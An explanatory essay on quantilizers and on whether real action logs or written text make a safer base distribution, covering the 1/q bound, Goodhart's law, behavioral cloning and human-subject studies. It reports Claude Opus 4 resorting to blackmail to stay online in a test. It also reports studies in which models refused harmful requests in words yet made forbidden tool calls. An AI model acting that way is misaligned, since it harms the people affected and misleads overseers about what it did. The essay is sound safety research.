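# Records of real actions versus written text as the base for quantilizers

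## Quantilizers, behavioral cloning and the base distribution

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that pursues a goal only to a limited degree. It starts with a base distribution, a probability distribution over possible actions that its designers trust to be mostly harmless. It ranks those actions by how well they serve a stated goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper. The design belongs to soft optimization, a family of methods that pursue a goal without pushing so hard that they exploit every error in it. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers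 could build today.

Any safety a quantilizer has comes from its base distribution. Taylor suggested a base of human actions. Developers can get one by training a model on records of what people did, or by training it on what people wrote and asking it what a person would do. Whether the choice matters depends on what the base has to supply.

### Why maximizing a stated goal goes wrong

Designers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually tracks what they want. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, gives the example of a paperclip factory. The number of paperclips a factory makes tends to track how useful it is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is likely to be quite bad for the owner. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists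 several real cases on a smaller scale. A system that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error maximized its score by circling to hit one boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that had to swim or walk gained free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions.

The general pattern is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once someone optimizes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, separates several mechanisms behind it. In a mild case, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get a somewhat worse team than the usual link between height and skill would suggest. Extremal Goodhart is more worrying, because strong optimization pushes a system outside the range of cases where the proxy was correlated with the goal. There may be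 no sign of this under weak optimization.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the proxy and the true goal (how large the rare, extreme gaps are). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. This is a problem for designers, because someone who accidentally left something out of a goal cannot describe the tail of what they left out.

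Hidden cost is the harm an action causes that the stated goal does not account for. A maximizer takes the highest-scoring action, even if its hidden cost is enormous.

### The definition and the 1/q bound

Let D be the base distribution, U the score that the stated goal gives each action, and q a number above 0 and no greater than 1. A quantilizer ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones until together they hold a fraction q of the base's probability, and samples among them in proportion to D. This gives a new distribution, Q. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under D. "The top 10%" means the best-scoring actions that together hold 10% of the probability, not 10% of the items on a list, so an action that people almost never take fills almost none of the quota, however well it scores.

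Suppose a system must free disk space on a company's server, and its base reflects what administrators do when they get this job. The stated goal measures only how many gigabytes are freed.

| Action | Base D | Space freed | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 60% | 2 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 30% | 5 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
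| Move archives to another disk | 8% | 20 GB | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old backups | 1.9999% | 40 GB | 19.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Wipe the customer database | 0.0001% | 900 GB | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |

Wiping the database is a disaster with a base probability of one in a million. It also has the best score on the list, so the maximizer does it every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it once in 10,000 tries, which is the highest rate that q allows for an action with this base probability.

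The proof is short. Among the actions that the quantilizer keeps, each one's probability grows by a factor of 1/q, because the kept actions held only a fraction q of the total and must now add up to 1. The action at the cutoff may get less than this (deleting backups does, in the q = 0.01 column), and discarded actions get zero. So for every action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The quotient Q(a)/D(a) is the density ratio: how many times likelier an action is under the new policy than under the base. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality intact, and adding up over all actions gives

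E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q,

where E_Q[c] and E_D[c] are the average hidden costs under the quantilizer and under the base. In its announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute puts the same result in numbers: relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as relying on the base, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. To recover the database figure, set c to 1 for the disaster and 0 for everything else.

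Those last steps don't use the score U, so the bound holds however badly the designers wrote the goal, even if it favors exactly the worst actions in the base. A quantilizer also achieves the highest expected score possible when no action's density ratio may exceed 1/q. It does this by raising the density ratio of the highest-scoring actions to that limit and giving the others zero probability.

### What the guarantee requires

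Using the bound requires already knowing the expected harm under the base distribution. If one in a hundred actions under the base is a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause a disaster every time without violating the bound. *Embedded Agency* describes choosing the fraction based on acceptable risk. Given a "trusted" distribution whose average error is below some threshold c, and an acceptable risk r, the quantilizer keeps the top fraction c/r. With an average error of 0.001 and an acceptable risk of 0.1, it keeps the top 1%. The survey compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely fine even though nobody has vouched for any particular apple. It leaves open where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate c.

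A uniform base distribution, which gives every option equal probability, is not necessarily a good one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies its results on power-seeking to several decision rules, including a quantilizer with a uniform base. Such a base can work under some conditions. In the simplest setting that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers, an agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Some of these observed rewards are false. The agent does well when the states that offer high reward far outnumber the corrupt ones, but in an unfamiliar world no one knows whether they do.

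In MIRI's summary, the base is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. This is appealing because harmful plans that people rarely attempt get little weight. People who want fewer cancer deaths do not ordinarily try to increase deaths from another terminal illness, so such a plan is unlikely under the base and cannot become much more likely in the quantilizer, however well it scores on cancer rates. The same reasoning answers an older worry that an unambitious AI system might build an ambitious one. A quantilizer avoids this as long as delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base. That depends on the data, since delegation would be common in a log from an office whose staff hand half their tasks to software agents.

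In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) place a similar trust in human behavior but use a different method. They blend a human policy into a learning agent's own, assuming that most human behavior is ethical whatever goal it serves. A quantilizer needs the stronger assumption that the average harm per action, including the rare actions that do a great deal of harm, is small enough to stay acceptable when multiplied by 1/q.

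Carey gives the premise a precise form. He splits the designer's true reward U* into the explicit reward U, which the system receives, and an implicit reward I, which it never sees, so that U* = U + I. Human demonstrations supply the base D. They demonstrate I *k*-adequately if

E_D[I] ≥ −k,

which means that the people who gave the demonstrations lose, on average, no more than k through things the explicit reward leaves out. If I is never positive, so that the unstated part of the goal can only subtract, then hidden cost is just −I and the earlier bound becomes

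E_Q[U*] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

With k = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the true result falls at most 5 points short of the explicit reward on average. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) suggests that k should be small because teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This reasoning is sensible for frequent mistakes, but a failure that a teacher has committed once in twenty years is easy to forget and could still dominate the average.

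The condition that I is never positive matters because people's actions also do good that nobody scores, and this good can mask unscored harm. Carey's general theorem allows I to be as high as some cap c (a constant here, not the cost function above), and the guaranteed limit on loss then rises from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.01 the extra term is 99c. The limit rises because a base can contain large harms and still have a respectable average if large benefits offset them, and a quantilizer may keep the harms while discarding the benefits. If I has no limit in either direction, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only plain imitation keeps one. If I has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or outright maximizing, not from a quantilizer in between. MIRI similarly acknowledges that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have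 very high or very low expected utility, as a surgeon's or central banker's decisions might.

In the comments on Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), a reader pointed out that the guarantee relies on an upper limit to each action's hidden harm. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the guarantee requires only that the average harm be finite and low. But without some limit on the worst case, it is hard to see how anyone would establish that the average is low, since a single unobserved catastrophe could outweigh everything on record.

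### Single steps and whole sequences

So far "action" has meant a single choice. Work on a computer consists of thousands of small choices, and the guarantee changes greatly depending on how many of them the quantilizer selects at a time.

In a ten-step task, a quantilizer that works step by step with q = 0.1 can make each step up to 10 times more likely than it was under the base distribution. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach 10^10. A disastrous sequence that people would produce once in a hundred billion attempts could then occur one time in ten. If the quantilizer draws complete ten-step sequences and keeps the top tenth of them, the density ratio is at most 10, and the probability of the same disaster is at most one in ten billion.

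Stepwise selection is less risky when harm simply adds up over unrelated steps, because the bound then applies to each step separately and the total harm is at most 10 times the base's total. The problem arises when harm depends on how the steps combine. For example, a system might write a forty-character command one character at a time, always choosing from the better half of the likely next characters. No single character is dangerous or even unusual, but the density ratio for the finished command can reach 2^40, about a trillion, and a few forty-character commands will erase a disk. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly.

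For a computer log the numbers get silly. A thousand steps at the very mild setting of q = 0.5 allow a ratio of roughly 10^301, which is no protection. To hold the whole sequence to a ratio of 100 while selecting at each step, the system could discard less than half a percent of the base's probability per step, and it would act almost exactly like the people it imitates. (A KL budget, which caps the average logarithm of the density ratio rather than every ratio, is a looser limit still.)

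Selecting whole sequences is the sounder choice, and a system can easily approximate it by drawing 100 sequences from the base, scoring them, and carrying out the best. This makes no sequence more than 100 times likelier, because a sequence must appear in one of the 100 draws to be chosen. But the scoring must happen before anything takes effect. The system can't send 100 versions of an email and then keep the best, so it needs a simulator or a written plan that it can judge in advance. The environment also responds between steps, and a fixed list of clicks no longer works if an unexpected window opens. For this reason, when Carey applies his theory to tasks with many steps, he treats the "action" as a whole policy, a rule that gives a response to each situation the system may meet.

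If the unit is a complete job and a job takes 2,000 clicks, a log of 100,000 clicks provides only fifty examples for building a base distribution.

### Behavioral cloning and the kinds of data

No one can write the base distribution down by hand. Jermyn's post takes up a solution he finds in section 3.1 of Taylor's paper, which is to train a generative model on human actions and use it as the base. A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its data.

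The most direct way to do this is behavioral cloning. Developers record situations (for example, what was on the screen and what had happened so far) and the action a person took in each. They then use supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the situation, adjusting it to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Given a new situation, the trained model, called a clone, assigns a probability to every available action, which is the form a quantilizer requires. It can also generate entire sequences by sampling one action after another.

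When the base is a clone, D in the formulas is the clone, and E_D[c] is the clone's hidden cost, not that of the people behind the data. Records from careful staff therefore do not give a careful base if the clone differs from the staff where care matters. A quantilizer also needs a variety of actions to choose from. A near-perfect predictor of one person might put almost all its probability on the one thing that person is about to do, which leaves nothing to select. A poor predictor spreads its probability widely, but partly because of its own uncertainty. Pooling many people's records adds real variety, since different people handle the same job differently.

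Cloning works on any record of behavior, but records differ in the circumstances in which people made them. An operational record is a log of actions taken during real work, with consequences for the person acting or for someone else. Examples are an accountant's sessions in a payments system and the switching log of a power-grid operator. A staged demonstration is a series of actions someone performs to record them, usually with nothing else at stake. Carey trained his clones partly on such demonstrations. He played 901 rounds of a game in which a car must climb out of a valley, and he and a student volunteer produced several thousand runs of another game in about four hours, restarting whenever the figure on the screen fell over.

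Ordinary language models are trained on written text, such as books, web pages, manuals, arguments and fiction. A model that predicts text is in one sense a clone too, but the behavior it clones is writing. Jermyn's post moves from actions to text within a few lines. It begins with a model of the actions humans take, and its worked example is a model trained on human writing, with a prompt that asks for a good person's description of how they intend to do a task. The output is a plan as someone might word it, and describing an action, such as deleting the backups, does not carry it out. People also write about things they never did, would never do, or only heard about.

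These categories overlap somewhat. A working server's command history is both text and an operational record, and signing a contract is an act that consists of writing. A training video recorded on a live system is staged but can have real consequences. Still, most large collections of data fall mainly into one category. A quantilizer can use any of them as its base distribution D, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of D, so the question is which kind of data gives a base whose hidden harm is known to be low.

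## The case for actions taken under real stakes

An operational record contains only things that somebody did. The case for using such records as a base distribution rests on three claims. First, writers rarely bear the consequences of what they write, so text includes fiction, boasts and plans that nobody would carry out. Second, people who act do bear consequences, which filters out much that is reckless. Third, recorded actions are the same kind of thing as the system's output, so the base's hidden cost applies to what the system will do.

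The evidence on these claims comes from economists, psychologists and people who test language models, none of whom were studying quantilizers. It supports some of the case and contradicts an important part of it.

### What people write about

People don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. An administrator who wipes the customer database has to write an incident report, and other people may retell the story for years, while one who deletes temporary files tells nobody. In the server example, administrators wiped the database once in a million jobs, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did it at most once in 10,000. Suppose that wiping the database makes up one in 1,000 of the written accounts of freeing disk space, and that a text model reproduces this frequency. With that model as its base, the same quantilizer may wipe the database as often as once in ten jobs.

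Written text includes fiction, which adds actions that nobody has taken. A log of accountants' work, by contrast, has no scenes in which a computer blackmails someone to avoid being switched off. In a 2025 test scenario, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online. Ars Technica, in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), reports that the company now thinks the model most likely learned this kind of behavior from science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." This is a plausible example of the problem, but it relies on a company's explanation of its own product's behavior, and testing that explanation properly would take a second model trained on the same text without the stories.

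Some writers have a lot at stake, such as a doctor writing a prescription or an engineer writing instructions she will have to follow herself. But documents like these are a small part of a language model's training data.

### Spending one's own money

If consequences filter out recklessness, people should be more careful when they make a real choice than when they only describe one. Economists have tested this many times for one consequence, losing money. To value something without a market price, such as a cleaner river, they often ask people what they would pay for it. In some experiments they also ask people to actually pay, and they call the difference between the stated and real payments hypothetical bias.

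Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies, each of which used the same method to get the hypothetical and the actual amount. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual amounts was 1.35, but a few ratios were far higher. Later reviews give larger figures. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, which covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers, reports that hypothetical payments were 3.2 times actual ones on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, reports a factor of two. These figures are less inconsistent than they look, because the reviews cover different studies and a few very large ratios can pull an average well above a median.

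People are more careful with their money when they will really lose it. This matters for a quantilizer because it selects from the top of its base. Suppose the goal is to raise as much money as possible for a river, and the base consists of what people say they would give. The top 1% of those answers will contain a disproportionate number of pledges that nobody would honor, because exaggerated answers are large. A base of actual payments doesn't have this problem.

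In these studies, though, the person who makes the choice bears the cost. People mostly overstate their generosity, and the results may be quite different for actions that harm someone else.

### Hurting someone else for money

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, had participants choose between profit and another person's pain. Each participant received a real £20 note and met a supposed second volunteer who was working with the researchers. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to the volunteer. Spending nothing meant the strongest shock, and spending the full pound canceled it. The participant felt a mild sample shock beforehand and, after each choice, watched a video of the volunteer's hand that seemed live but was an earlier recording of real shocks. At the end, a random multiplier could raise the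 remaining money to as much as £200.

Participants did more harm when the choice was real than when they imagined it. The 20 people who made the choice for real kept an average of £12.52 of their £20, while the 26 who read a short description said they would keep an average of £1.53. Everyone in the real group kept some of the money, while 7% of those who only read about it said they would. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% expected participants to be kinder when the choice was real.

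Real stakes made people behave much worse than others said they would, which is a serious problem for the claim about filtering. The share of the £20 that people kept, a rough measure of hidden cost, was 0.63 for the real choices and 0.08 for the written answers. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's guarantee limits the cost to about 0.77 if the base consists of written answers and 6.3 if it consists of real choices. The limit of 6.3 has no effect, since nobody can keep more than all of the money. Neither result is good, but the text is the better base here by a factor of eight.

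The experiment was small, and part of the contrast comes from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The average and spread of their answers are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 people kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. In the real version, someone who held back a few pence in a single round would count as having kept some of the money. The two groups also signed up for studies with different descriptions, one about economics and one about psychology. FeldmanHall and colleagues consider the contrast too large for this to explain all of it.

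The second study matters more for choosing a base. It included three further versions in which the money and the shocks were imaginary, each more concrete than the last: a longer written description, a computer task with all 20 rounds, and a version in which the participant also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed. In the most concrete version, they kept about as much as people playing for real money.

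So the gap between what people said and what they did largely closed, even though nothing was at stake. The vividness of the situation may have changed their behavior, in which case a realistic staged demonstration could reveal much the same conduct as an operational record. With only 15 people in the most concrete version, the study can't rule out a moderate difference, but it does weaken the assumption that real consequences are what set action records apart.

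### When the person choosing has nothing to gain

Participants in the shock experiment profited from doing harm. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment without that profit. It was a real version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one bystander instead of five. Each of 192 students entered a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. If the student did nothing for 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

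In the real version, 16% of the students let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% of those who only read about it. On average, the real choices would have hurt 1.64 mice and the hypothetical ones 2.36, so this time the real choices were less harmful if only the number of mice matters. A person who thinks it is wrong to redirect harm onto a bystander would judge the real choices worse. A quantilizer's designers would have to decide between these views before they could call either base safer.

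The students in the laboratory had also answered ten written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. Answers to the same dilemmas did predict the choices of the students who only read about the mice, which suggests that written dilemmas are fairly good at predicting other written answers. One weakness is that the stakes were real only to the extent that the students believed in them, and the students were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would follow. However, Bostyn and colleagues got the same results after leaving out the skeptics, and most students reported strong discomfort.

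Colman, Gold and Pulford had reservations, and pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons earlier. In one of these, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people judged whether a fellow player or an audience member in a small game show had more of a duty to press the button. Describing the show and staging it gave opposite results. This may be because people answering a question calmly can't predict what they will do when they are worked up.

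Newer studies find a closer link between what people say they would do and what they do. Bostyn's group ran a version with people in place of mice and with real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, which covers 794 participants, answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. About a third of the participants changed their choice the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Participants also gave reasons that a log of button presses would not show, such as the idea that pain is easier to bear in company.

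Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested the link over a longer period. He went back to people who had answered written trolley problems four or five years before, and 301 of them took part in a version with money on the tracks. Each person chose which of several strangers would lose a $1 bonus, knowing that the choice might count and that their own dollar was safe. The old answers did predict the new choices. Few people did harm by standing by: when he split the group by how strongly people showed traits such as sadism and narcissism, 2.6% of one half and 6.8% of the other let the larger number of bonuses go at least once. (The half with more of these traits did better, contrary to what he had predicted.)

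A test with only a dollar at stake is weak evidence of character, but together with the mouse experiment it suggests that people seldom choose the more harmful option when they have nothing to gain from it. Those who hurt the other volunteer in the shock experiment stood to make money, and that may explain more of their behavior than the fact that their choices were real.

### Harm in words and harm in deeds

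If a base produces written plans that another part of the system carries out, the 1/q bound still holds, but it is relative to the average harm that carrying out the base's plans would cause. Nobody has carried out most of those plans, and the harm also depends on how the system interprets them. "Clear out the old backups" could lead to a harmless command or a terrible one. The actions in an operational record have already had their effects, so people can try to count the damage, though it is unclear how well they can do this for rare harms.

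Developers could avoid the intermediate plan by letting a language model choose actions itself. Many systems already do this through tool calls, which are structured commands that a program executes, such as a database query or a bank transfer. But two studies from 2026 find that models that are careful in conversation are often not as careful with their tools, so a base that looks safe when judged by its text may not be safe when it acts.

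Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models that were among the most capable in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models worked in six regulated fields, among them finance, law and pharmaceuticals, with simulated tools that gave access to planted personal data. Most requests used known tricks for getting models to break their rules. The researchers defined in advance which tool calls were forbidden, and software checked each run for them. The tests produced 17,420 usable runs.

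With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any request), Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Much of Claude's lead came from not using the tools at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% avoided forbidden calls, depending on the model. All six models avoided forbidden calls more often with an added warning to check authorization first, with rates reaching 95% for Claude and 73% for GPT-5.2.

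Some runs contained both a refusal and the forbidden act. In one example, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. Even with the added warning, the researchers counted 219 such runs across the six models. When the instructions instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs in which it refused in words, compared with 7% for Claude. These runs are somewhat less contradictory than they seem, because the researchers scored the text that came after the last tool call. A model may have fetched the data, noticed what it was, and then declined to pass it on. That would be better than a leak, but a refusal that followed a real transfer or deletion would come too late to prevent it.

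*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five openly available models 384 matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and again with tools available. The last column of the table covers only the requests that the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
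|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. Command R looks the safest because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. A base distribution that seems harmless because it does little would be a poor choice for a quantilizer, since selecting for the stated goal will favor the samples that do act.

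Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests, and took the average difference as a signal associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. In a pair of runs where only one had an unsafe call, that run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weaker signal is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

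Their matched requests differed in wording, since the versions with tools named the tools to use, and this may have pushed the models toward using them. Cartagena and Teixeira checked for this by describing only the objective in half of their runs, and five of their six models did about as badly either way. They also cite earlier work with similar findings, such as Kumar and colleagues' result that a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat.

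Together these studies make a good case that a record of safe conversation is weak evidence that a model's actions will be safe. They don't show that a model cloned from operational records would do better, because neither study tested one. The models they tested had also been trained to refuse, and the habit of refusing that they acquired in chat didn't carry over to actions. A model trained only to predict text might behave differently. A log of actions may also record them in a different form from the one the new system uses. If staff clicked through menus and the new system sends commands directly to the database, someone still has to translate the clicks into commands. A confirmation box that made people stop and think may have no equivalent in the command.

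### Who pays for the harm

The results of the experiments on people are easier to reconcile when we consider who bore the loss or pain. In the valuation studies, people lost their own money and were more careful than their words suggested. In the shock experiment, participants kept the cash while a stranger felt the pain, and they were far less careful than others had said they would be.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Let g(a) be what a person gains from an action, c(a) the harm they expect it to do, and s the share of that harm that they will bear themselves. Someone who cares only about their own interests will take the action when g(a) > s·c(a). Every action that such people take, and that therefore gets into the record, satisfies

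c(a) < g(a)/s.

If nobody can gain more than £1,000 from a single action, a person who bears all of the harm will never knowingly do more than £1,000 worth of it. A person who bears 1% of the harm may do up to £100,000 worth, and for a person who bears none of it there is no limit. Jermyn doubted anyone could find this kind of upper limit on harm, but real stakes supply one when the person acting bears a large enough share. Conscience also helps, because it makes people give some weight to others' losses. Even in the shock experiment, participants gave up an average of £7.48 to spare a stranger.

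The limit is weakest for the largest harms, because people can't lose more than they have. These are also the harms for which a quantilizer most needs the limit, since they can dominate the average. An employee whose job is worth £50,000 to him bears at most a thousandth of a £50 million disaster, and his share shrinks further as the harm grows. Pilots are an exception, since they die in the crash along with their passengers. A record of how pilots fly therefore comes from people with about as much at stake as anyone could have. A person operating a drone from a desk has a similar job but a much smaller share of the risk.

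Delay also reduces the share. An administrator who wipes the live database will hear about it within minutes. If he deletes old backups instead, the harm may come a year later, when somebody needs to restore a file and he has moved to another company. His log will record a quick and successful job. When customer data leaks, the customers and the person who was careless with it may never find out who was responsible.

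Stakes can also push people toward harm. In the best-known result from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's instructions up to what they believed was a 450-volt shock to another person. Vives and Caspar (2025) cite this result in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* but warn against building a general theory on it, because the outcome varied with the setting. Much of the work in an operational record was also done on instructions. An employee whose manager counts closed tickets is penalized for being slow and careful, but may face no penalty when haste harms a customer.

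The formula covers only harm that the person expected. An administrator with as much to lose as anyone can still wipe a database by typing the wrong server name. Past accidents make people more careful, and those who cause too many tend to lose their jobs, so records from experienced staff should contain fewer accidents. Both effects require the harm to come back to the person who caused it, soon and clearly enough for someone to make the connection. This happens with most outages when an administrator is on call for the machines he changes. If he hands each machine to another team at the end of the day, that team will discover most of his mistakes.

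## The case for written text

A base of written text would be fairly easy to build, because language models already exist. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes prompting a model for a good person's plan, drawing many plans, and keeping the one that best serves the stated goal.

Text often explains why people did things, which is a stronger argument for using it than convenience. A clone that copies actions without the reasons can do a lot of harm even if every action in its data was harmless.

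### Prompting for a good and capable person

If the designers draw only one plan, the system should be about as capable and as safe as an ordinary good person. The prompt doesn't guarantee this, since the model may portray someone who is good only in their own opinion. To get better plans, Jermyn suggests asking for a good and extremely capable person, but this also makes bad outcomes more likely. The model might portray a biologist who invents something very beneficial that happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn regards this as a danger of giving humans more capabilities, not one specific to AI.

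Drawing more plans adds to the danger. The best of many plans may come from a biologist on the best day of her life, or from one more capable than any who is likely to exist. It may also come from a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist, and Jermyn doesn't know how to prevent this. The quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 1/q times as often as the model produces one. But the model's rate is hard to know for a given prompt, and it may be much higher for tasks that few humans could do.

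Jermyn also doubts that the method is worth the computing it takes. Choosing the best of N plans gives about log₂ N bits of selection, so 100 plans give 6.6 bits and 200 give 7.6. Each further bit doubles the computing. He thinks developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer.

One reader commented that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than other AI systems, not safer than the generative model it draws from. It can achieve this if the training data are safe and the task needs little filtering. The reader thought unsafe training data a more serious problem than the trade-off between power and safety, and suggested training a second model on the filtered plans to reduce the computation needed.

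Another reader pointed out that if the data include rewards, designers can skip the ranking and ask the model for behavior that earned a reward in the top 5%. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a flaw in this shortcut with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners begin with a heart, because most players who begin with a diamond play a heart later and lose. A model asked to play like a winner therefore begins with a heart two times out of three, although it could win every time with diamonds. A quantilizer that scores complete sequences by their chance of winning avoids this mistake, and with q = 1/8 it always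 plays three diamonds.

The same reader proposed feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for pretty good research gradually rises. Jermyn preferred this to asking for a superhuman researcher directly, but he could imagine a series of small improvements ending in a very dangerous model. The base would also consist more and more of the model's own work, which nobody had a reason to trust.

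### What a log leaves out

Text covers far more situations than action logs do, including many that never arose while anyone was logging actions. It also describes options that people considered and rejected, which leave no trace in a log. For example, a log may show that an administrator moved some archives to another disk. In an email that afternoon, she may have explained that she decided against deleting the old backups because the auditors still need them. Manuals include warnings against actions that a careful person never takes, and accident reports describe what led to a disaster and often what would have prevented it.

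This partly answers the objection that disasters are overrepresented in text. In the server example, wiping the customer database made up one in 1,000 written accounts but only one in a million real jobs. But an accident report makes clear that the wipe was a mistake, so a prompt that specifies a good and capable administrator should make the model less likely to repeat it. If the prompt eliminates 99% of the wipes, their rate falls to one in 100,000. This is still ten times the rate among real administrators, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then wipe the database at most once in 1,000 jobs, instead of once in ten. The prompt is also about what people intend to do, and people often say they will act more kindly than they do.

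Clones trained without written reasoning also seem to be less competent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, collected demonstrations from people working on their own computers. A model trained directly on about 27,000 of these completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. A fuller recipe that added written reasoning to each step reached 18.5%, but it changed other things too, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the reasoning. In a narrower comparison, adding more detail and checks for earlier errors to the reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. Their largest model, trained on more data, reached 45%.

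### Copying answers without the method

A clone may also be unable to do a task the way people do it. In Taylor's example, a person and an AI system can both solve a Sudoku puzzle, but the system can't use the person's method. If it learns to imitate the person, it will produce grids that look right but usually contain errors. A quantilizer with these grids as its base will rarely solve the puzzle either. If one grid in 100,000 is correct, q = 0.01 raises the success rate to at most one in 1,000. For the quantilizer to succeed reliably, its designers would need a q of about one in 100,000, and the limit on harm would then be 100,000 times the base's harm.

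Imitation can even make failures more common. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over exactly as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so by many natural measures of similarity the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Its failure rate is then 20 times the person's, before a quantilizer has selected anything. A clone of experienced operators could similarly reproduce their slips better than their diagnoses, because slips are easier to copy.

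Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to do the task in a way the system can imitate. The person must always complete the task while looking as much like the machine as possible, and the machine tries to look like the person. A second AI system tries to tell them apart. In the blocks example, the person would work slowly. But such demonstrations are staged, because nobody works that way for their own purposes. Text already contains many demonstrations of this kind. For example, a textbook solution to a Sudoku puzzle goes through the deductions one at a time so that a reader who couldn't have found them can follow.

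### Mistaking an effect for a cause

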